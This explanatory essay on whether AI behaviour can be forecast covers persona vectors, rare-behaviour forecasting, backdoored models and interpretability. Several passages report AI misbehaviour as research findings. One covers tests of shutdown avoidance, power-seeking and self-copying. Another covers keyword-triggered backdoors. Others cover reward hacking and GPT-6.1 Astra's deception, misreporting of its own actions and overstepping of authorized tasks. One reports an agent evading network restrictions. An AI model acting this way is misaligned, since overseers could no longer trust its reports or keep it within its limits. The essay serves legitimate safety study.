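Although the explanation is still unsettled, researchers can already make some forecasts before fine-tuning. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced one method, persona vectors, in 2025. They start with a description of a trait, such as evil, and use it to prompt a model both to show the trait and to avoid it. Inside the model, the signals at a given layer form a long list of numbers. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the persona vector is a difference between two averages:

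v = (mean signals with the trait) − (mean signals without it).

Suppose the signals were only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for evil answers and (1, 1) for kind ones. The vector is the difference, (2, 0), so only the first number carries information about the trait. If that number averages 2.5 for one fine-tuning dataset and 1.2 for another, one would expect the first dataset to make the model more evil than the second would. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken the trait by adding or subtracting a multiple of the vector while the model is running.

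*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues, in the original work, found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how much of the trait the model then showed. They also proposed measuring training data along the vector to flag suspicious datasets before anyone trains on them. Only this second use is a forecast made before training. It predicts whether a trait will increase or decrease, and roughly by how much, but only for traits that someone has already named. Researchers can calculate it without a population of trained networks, though they need some to check how well it works. The method can reveal effects that aren't obvious from the data. For example, fine-tuning on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made models more evil by this measure.

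Li and colleagues predicted which questions would get the most evil answers from a model after fine-tuning. They took 822 questions from chatbot users that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal signals for each question and measured their distance from the average signals for the fine-tuning questions. After fine-tuning, the questions closest to that average tended to get the most evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a question's distance and how evil its answer was averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer questions always got more evil answers. The correlation was almost zero before fine-tuning.

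The correlation probably overstates how well the method predicts the answer to a single question, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at similar distances. They also reported the correlation for the layer where it was strongest, although many other layers gave similar results. The method ranks questions by risk but doesn't by itself estimate how often the answers will be harmful.

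Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the scores of individual questions, also from signals recorded before fine-tuning, and could explain 20% to 50% of the variation. But they fitted their formula to the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions and tested it on others, so a developer would have to fine-tune the model before using the formula. They also found that, for one model trained on risky financial advice, answers to other questions became more harmful as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule hardly altered this relation. With the model and data fixed, the loss can therefore track a change in behaviour, but a developer who has only the loss can't tell what that change is.

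### A test of forecasts across many models

The broadest test so far is *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by a different group. It covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy. A forecaster had to give the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a given failure mode clearly more common. To find the true outcome, the researchers asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. An increase counted as clear if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

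The best forecaster used a simple statistical formula to turn four numbers into a probability. The first two were how often the failure mode had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the model already chose the bad answers. The other two were language models' ratings of how consistently the dataset encouraged the failure mode and how strongly it encouraged misbehaviour of any kind.

Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets. Given a random case where the failure mode increased and another where it did not, the forecaster assigned the first a higher probability about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading language models asked to make the forecast directly scored between 48% and 65%.

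The probabilities themselves were only moderately informative. The failure mode increased in about 22% of the test cases. Someone who always answered 22% would have a mean squared error of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The forecaster's error was 0.134, about a fifth lower.

This forecaster relies on Hayek's concession, since it learns how often each failure mode appears across a population of fine-tuned networks. But most of its information comes from the content of the data, and it did better than methods that were given data on how other models had behaved after fine-tuning on the same dataset. It predicts before training how the rate of a failure mode will change, but it doesn't predict a goal. The main doubt is whether it extends beyond multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used its warnings to remove suspicious examples, the resulting models did better on most multiple-choice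 comparisons but not clearly better in long conversations. They tested only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples, whereas developers also use reinforcement learning, where the examples partly depend on what the model does during training.

### Rare behaviour in a trained model

A developer may test a trained model on only a few thousand queries, but users may send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for forecasting behaviour that a test of this size would probably miss.

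A model often gives different answers to the same query because the computer samples each token at random, so every query has its own probability of producing a bad answer. Even if that probability is one in a million for each of a million queries, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 63%. Some queries are also far more dangerous than others, so the largest probabilities matter most.

Jones and colleagues estimate these probabilities for a small sample of queries and fit a curve to the ten largest. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that for large n

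−ln Q(n) = c/n^k,

where c and k are constants. This has the same form as the Apple formula for test scores, with the number of queries in place of compute. It follows from a standard result in probability about extreme values, under conditions that may not hold for every behaviour.

For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 produces a bad answer once in a million attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 attempts. Then −ln Q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will produce a bad answer about 0.2% of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

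One test of this kind of forecasting used requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. From 900 queries, it forecast how likely the model was to give a dangerous answer to the riskiest of 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. That margin is wide, but the forecast still gives a developer much more information than a test that recorded no bad answers.

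They also studied what they called misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 instructions telling a model what kind of assistant to be, and gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 for questions where no instruction in the small sample had made the bad choice the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

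Hayek's concession applies to this method too, but here the population is made up of queries to one network rather than many networks. The method forecasts a rate, or the worst case to expect among a certain number of queries, and does not predict how the next model will behave. Jones and colleagues assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the developer tested, which may not hold if a malicious user adapts to the model's answers.

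The method also works only if the sample includes slightly less dangerous neighbours of the dangerous queries. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that misbehave only when particular keywords or contexts appear. Such a model can look normal in ordinary tests. If no query in the sample comes near the trigger, the ten largest probabilities will not reflect the misbehaviour.

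### Coherent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the preferences of more capable language models were more coherent as a whole. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether the answers fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the preferred outcome has the higher one. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit, because no three numbers can satisfy all three choices.

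This result is not trivial if a model compares many outcomes. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and if a model chose at random, the chance that all its choices would fit a single ranking is only about one in ten million. But ten outcomes can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, all of them perfectly coherent. A forecast that the next model will be more coherent is therefore a pattern prediction, based on comparing models that developers have already trained. It doesn't specify which outcomes the next model will prefer.

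The coherence may also have sources other than learned goals. *Utility Engineering* raises the possibility that models merely repeat opinions, but concludes that real value systems emerge. A more capable model might give consistent answers because it understands the questions better, or because it has learned which opinions usually go together in text. Stated choices may also differ from what a model does when it has tools and a task to finish. To show that the utility function describes a learned goal, researchers would have to use it to predict actions in situations unlike the questions.

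### Consistent and random errors

A model that pursues the wrong goal makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, whereas an erratic model makes different mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They gave a model the same task several times and divided its error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. For a numerical answer, the standard formula is

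mean squared error = bias² + variance.

If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4, a variance of 0 and a mean squared error of 16. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 otherwise has no bias, a variance of 16 and the same mean squared error. Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance its incoherence, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

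In one study, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and leading models tested. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, and the study concluded that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence. This is some evidence against the idea that every serious failure of a capable model will come from steady pursuit of a wrong goal. It may be compatible with the finding that preferences become more coherent, since a model could give consistent answers to short questions about outcomes and still act erratically during a long task.

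Random errors are easier to forecast in total. The average of 100 independent answers from the second model would usually be within about 0.4 of the correct value, but the first model's average would still be wrong by 4. Averaging helps only if the errors can cancel out. If an agent deletes a company's records in one attempt out of a thousand, the other 999 attempts don't restore them.

The division also depends on what varies. Hägele and colleagues compared repeated attempts by the same trained model. An error that is consistent within one model can still vary between seeds, as the shortcut did among the copies of BERT. A developer could therefore measure one model's errors accurately and still not know whether the next run will share them. The method describes how a trained model fails and in which direction its errors change as tasks get longer, but it doesn't predict which goal another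 model will learn.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it sometimes used external tools when this could be unsafe.

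The model had also improved in that it was less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault that OpenAI calls model laziness. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. This trade-off might have supported a pattern prediction before training, since an agent that learns to persist may also persist when it should stop and ask. But OpenAI could not have used that prediction to determine whether this particular model would fall below its standard for release.

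OpenAI learned that by testing the trained model. The news reports do not say whether OpenAI had made a forecast, and they give no rates to show the size of the change. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports only that the model did worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that a different model was involved in a 20 September incident in which an agent in training got around network restrictions, so the incident is not evidence about this model.

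Hayek's concession is little help in forecasting how a new flagship model will behave before it is trained. A forecast would have to come from earlier models, which differ from the new one in more than their random seeds, or from a theory of how the training changes behaviour. OpenAI's tests showed that the model had become worse at staying within its limits, but not why, and OpenAI now plans to investigate the cause.

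## What complete access to a network changes

OpenAI could read every number in GPT-6.1 Astra but still had to test the model to find out how it behaved. Hayek thought the main obstacle to prediction was collecting the particular facts, and that a computer could do the rest. Anyone with enough storage can check this claim for a network, which nobody can do for a market. Simon and colleagues also point out that developers choose a network's equations of motion, the rules by which it changes, whereas researchers who study other complex systems often have to infer them from observations.

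Complete records help much more with some tasks than with others. A developer may want to replay a training run, predict a future one, or explain how a finished network works.

### Replaying a run and predicting one

A developer who has kept the code, seed and data can repeat a training run and get the same network, which an economist cannot do with a year of trading. Repeating a run exactly takes some care, because computers round numbers and the order of the arithmetic can affect the result. At the precision most programs use, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. Many chips adding in parallel may not always add in the same order. Even tiny differences can matter, since changing one bit of the starting weights in Jordan's image classifiers made two copies disagree as much as changing the whole seed did.

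Replaying a training run takes as much computation as the original run, and nobody can replay a run that has not happened. Carrying out every step of a planned run to find its result is the same as training the network. A forecast needs a method that takes less computation, such as a scaling law fitted to small models.

Even when a system's rules are completely known, a shorter way to predict its behavior can be useful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off according to a few fixed rules. One could calculate every future state with unlimited time, but when time is limited, it helps to notice that certain groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they travel across the grid. One can then predict where a glider will be without updating every cell, as long as nothing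 gets in its way. Interpretability researchers look for useful units of this kind inside neural networks.

### An algorithm inside a small network

The most complete explanation of this kind comes from a network that learned to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, on addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap round at 113 as hours do at 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

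The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such delayed jumps in 2022 and called them grokking.

To find out what the network had learned, Nanda and colleagues first looked at the internal signals for each input. As the input went from 0 to 112, the signals rose and fell in regular waves. A Fourier transform, which separates a signal into waves of different frequencies, showed that the network mainly used five of the 56 possible frequencies.

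This suggested an algorithm. For each frequency k, the network represents an input a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113. Its middle layers combine the values for a and b into the sine and cosine for a + b, using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The last layer then scores every possible answer c by adding up, over the five frequencies, terms proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

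Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, but one frequency would not reliably pick out that answer. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still gets 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost a full turn of 113. With k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. Only the right answer scores high at every frequency, so it has the highest total when the network adds the cosines together.

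The researchers then tested the explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made the loss much worse, while removing all other frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas made of sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3%. These results indicate that the network uses the waves, which could otherwise have been a by-product.

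### What changed before the jump

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back over the training run, and they defined two measures for doing so. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output. The excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs with only those five removed.

For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training pairs, and the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the excluded loss rose, a sign that the network was coming to depend on the five frequencies. The restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only after this gradual change, once weight decay had removed the memorized answers.

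Both measures can describe the run only in retrospect, because calculating them requires the five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers read from the finished network. Nothing in the task favours these five. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant, modulo 113, exchanges the frequencies but leaves correct sums correct, and the random starting weights favour no number over another. Chance in the starting weights and in the choice of training pairs must therefore decide which frequencies the network uses. A theorist might have made what Hayek called a pattern prediction, that the network would use a few waves, but could not have predicted which ones.

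The researchers also measured how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, which does not require knowing those frequencies in advance. But this measure rose sharply only during the final phase, when test accuracy was already jumping. They acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

Even the algorithm can vary. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found some networks that add in this clock-like way and others that use a second method based on circles, which they called the Pizza algorithm. A developer who knew only that a network could add would not know which method it used.

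The explanation did lead to some predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a theory by Varma and colleagues in which a memorizing circuit competes with a general one and weight decay favours the more efficient of the two. Memorizing is more efficient when the dataset is very small. The theory therefore predicted that a network that had already learned the general method would go back to memorizing if its training continued on few enough examples, and experiments confirmed this.

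It is less certain whether any of this applies to language models. According to Barez and colleagues, no study has shown that the quantitative results hold for large-scale pretraining, which differs in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes through the data. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, grokking did not occur without weight decay or something similar, and the delay disappeared when the network had enough training pairs.

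### Induction heads

Researchers have also found a circuit that forms in language models trained on ordinary text. A transformer's attention layers consist of heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes this circuit, a pair of heads that continues repeated sequences.

Suppose a text mentions "Ivo Marek" and later comes to "Ivo" again, and each name is a single token. An attention head in an early layer has already recorded at "Marek" that the previous token was "Ivo". At the second "Ivo", a head in a later layer uses this record to give most weight to "Marek", and makes "Marek" more likely as the next token. Olsson and colleagues call the second head an induction head. It also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it does not rely on a stored list of common phrases.

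The circuit fits Hayek's definition of organized complexity. If the two heads were in the opposite order, the record would arrive too late for the induction head to use, and the circuit would fail even though the network had the same parts. A model with one layer normally cannot form the circuit.

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The models' ability to use a long context improved sharply at the same time. The researchers measured this ability as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. If both losses start at 3.5, and the first later falls to 2.9 and the second to 3.3, the measure goes from 0 to −0.4. The training loss showed only a small bump during this period.

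"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested whether models learn from context by using induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed them. These heads normally require at least two layers, so the experiment changed the architecture to let a single layer form them. One-layer models then showed a sharp improvement in learning from context that they otherwise never show, and deeper models showed it sooner. In small models, disabling the induction heads greatly reduced the benefit of context. This is strong evidence for small models, but the evidence that induction heads account for most learning from context in large models is mainly correlational.

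Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, examined how these heads form in a controlled setting. Barez and colleagues summarize the result as a sharp overall change made up of gradual changes in many heads, whose effects largely add together. In the quanta model, the reverse happens, and sudden steps add up to a smooth curve. A smooth or sudden change in a total is therefore poor evidence of how its parts change.

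Researchers first discovered induction heads by examining trained language models. A developer can now expect these heads to form early in the training of a new model because they did so in earlier ones. Hayek allowed for this kind of forecast, which is based on a population of cases.

### Circuits in larger models

Nanda and colleagues did much of their analysis by hand, on a network with a single circuit, whereas a large model has a great many. In 2025, Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, a method that *WASD* (2026) describes. Researchers build a replacement model that imitates the original but has units that are easier to interpret. For one prompt at a time, they draw a graph of how these units affect one another and the answer. Someone then has to work out what each group of units does.

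In 2026, researchers began to automate this last step. Patel, Zhang and Hu gave a language model descriptions of the units and had it sort them into groups (*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, 2026). They tested it on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. In 97 of 100 prompts, it produced a group for the intermediate step, in this example the state. Arora, Wu and colleagues grouped units by what influences them and what they influence (*ADAG*, 2026). In Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, they found groups responsible for harmful advice given in response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. They could change the model's behaviour by adjusting these groups.

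The 97 successes are encouraging, but Patel and colleagues knew which intermediate step to look for. They also tried an open-ended search, which they present only as a proof of concept, in which a language model picked interesting graphs from 1,000 for people to review. Each graph also explains the answer to only one prompt, so a developer could not use it to predict what the model would do with a very different one.

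The graph also describes the replacement model rather than the original network. Two networks can produce the same output by different methods, as the Clock and Pizza networks do. Barez and colleagues warn that a replacement may therefore contain extra circuits or miss some of the original's. The original may contain a circuit for deception even if researchers find none in the replacement. The survey adds that detailed circuit analysis of the largest models can require too many resources, and that several explanations of one behaviour can fit the same experimental results.

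Barez and colleagues also looked for evidence that internal changes could give early warning of new abilities. In some language models, attention patterns that follow grammar formed before scores on a grammar test improved. In others, circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge was on a plateau. But almost all such evidence is retrospective. Researchers studied a finished mechanism and then looked for it in earlier saved copies of the model, much as Nanda and colleagues did. Barez and colleagues say these signals must be tested prospectively before they can be relied on.

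Training records can still support some forecasts. The survey describes work by Abahana and colleagues on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward while its answers get worse for users. Their statistical model predicts reward hacking from signs such as how uncertain the reward is and how varied the answers are, without a detailed account of the network's circuits. Given one case that later involves reward hacking and one that does not, it gives the first a higher risk 82% of the time.

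### Hayek's computers with the case open

Hayek argued that people who found computers in nature would need the theory that determines their structure. Nanda and colleagues supplied something close to this for one network. However, that network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a table of its answers would predict it just as well. The theory is more useful for predicting what happens if someone alters the network. An investigator could not learn from a table of answers that removing frequency 14 would do more damage than removing frequency 15.

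No table could cover everything a language model does, and a model may misbehave only on rare inputs that ordinary tests miss. Barez and colleagues report that in 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues detected such behaviour from models' internal signals. This supports Hayek's view that one needs to know about a system's structure. The test was limited because researchers had planted the behaviour, and behaviour that nobody knew about would be harder to find.

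Hayek's view of statistics now looks too strict. Nanda and colleagues discovered the algorithm partly with statistical tools, including the Fourier transform and measures of how much variation a formula explains. Hayek's imagined investigators could only enter inputs and record outputs. Researchers can measure any part of a network, remove it and run the same input again, whereas an economist cannot repeat a year with one firm removed from the economy.

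Interpretability researchers work on Scheall's theory problem for trained networks. For a network that has not been trained yet, part of the data problem also returns, because its developers can record the starting weights but not the final ones.

### Li's argument that deep networks are organized

Interpretability researchers find organization circuit by circuit. Shawn Li (2022), in *Complexity from Adaptive-Symmetries Breaking*, proposed instead that deep networks as a whole are organized complex systems. They consist of many simple nonlinear units in a hierarchy and cannot be reduced to a sum of separate contributions. Li argues that, unlike in a gas, a small change in one place can have effects at every scale.

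Li describes a network as a collection of "basis circuits" made of connected neurons. At first, each circuit is equally likely to push the output up or down, which Li calls an adaptive symmetry. A training example that the network gets wrong breaks some of these symmetries. The broken symmetries store information about the data, while the unbroken ones allow the network to learn more. Li concludes that training can reduce a network's error on its dataset to zero if the network has enough unbroken symmetries for the dataset's complexity.

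Li checked the theory on a 12-layer network with about ten million weights, which sorted photographs from a standard collection into two classes. This is narrow support for a claim about deep networks in general. The main result is also weak evidence that networks are organized, because very wide lazy networks can fit their training data perfectly while their weights stay almost random. Li's derivation relies on many small contributions producing a stable total, although Li treats them as more structured than gas particles.

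Networks do have the hierarchy and interactions that Li describes, and the induction circuit is a good example. But Li mostly assumes that these make the whole network an organized system, and builds a theory on that assumption. Weaver classified problems rather than systems, so the presence of organized circuits does not determine whether a network's average error is a problem of organized or disorganized complexity.

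### Measuring structure separately from randomness

Finzi and colleagues tried to put a number on structure. They define epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, as the structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

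The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, its length is the epiplexity and the second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

Suppose a program of 5,000 bits reduces a million bits of data to 400,000, for a total of 405,000. A more detailed program of 50,000 bits reduces the data to 380,000, for a total of 430,000. If these are the only candidates, the shorter program has the smaller total, so the epiplexity is 5,000 bits. A larger dataset can justify learning finer patterns. With ten times as much similar data, the totals are 4,005,000 and 3,850,000, so the longer program now has the smaller total and the epiplexity rises to 50,000 bits.

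Epiplexity and entropy match Weaver's three kinds of problem fairly well. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either, like a problem of simplicity. A million coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, like disorganized complexity. Photographs of animals have considerable epiplexity, like organized complexity. Shuffling their pixels leaves every pixel value as frequent as before, but almost nothing to learn. Weaver used mirror-image molecules to make the same point about arrangement.

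The result depends on the observer's computing power. A computer can generate digits from a seed, and cryptographers believe that no efficient method can distinguish a good generator's output from coin tosses without the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that such output has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer with limited computing time. Weaver's problem of ten billiard balls was likewise hard only because the calculation was so long.

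Nobody can search every possible program, so the researchers use neural networks to estimate epiplexity. The simplest estimate, which they call heuristic, is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. If a network's loss averages 0.5 above its final value while it trains on a billion new tokens, the area corresponds to about 90 megabytes of learned structure. A more rigorous method, which compares a student network with the teacher that generates its training data, is harder to calculate but often ranks datasets in a similar order.

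*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to markets, Hayek's subject. Even if a partly deterministic mechanism drives prices, an investor with limited computing power still has to discover it, and may fail even when everyone can see the data. This difficulty adds to the one Hayek described.

Epiplexity could therefore make part of Weaver's distinction measurable, but it is a property of data. To apply it to trained networks, researchers could treat the weights or answers of many copies as the data and measure how much structure a given amount of computation can find in them. The result would depend on whether they chose weights or answers, as Weaver's classification does. It would also be a single number, so, like the loss, it would not show which abilities a network has. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task.
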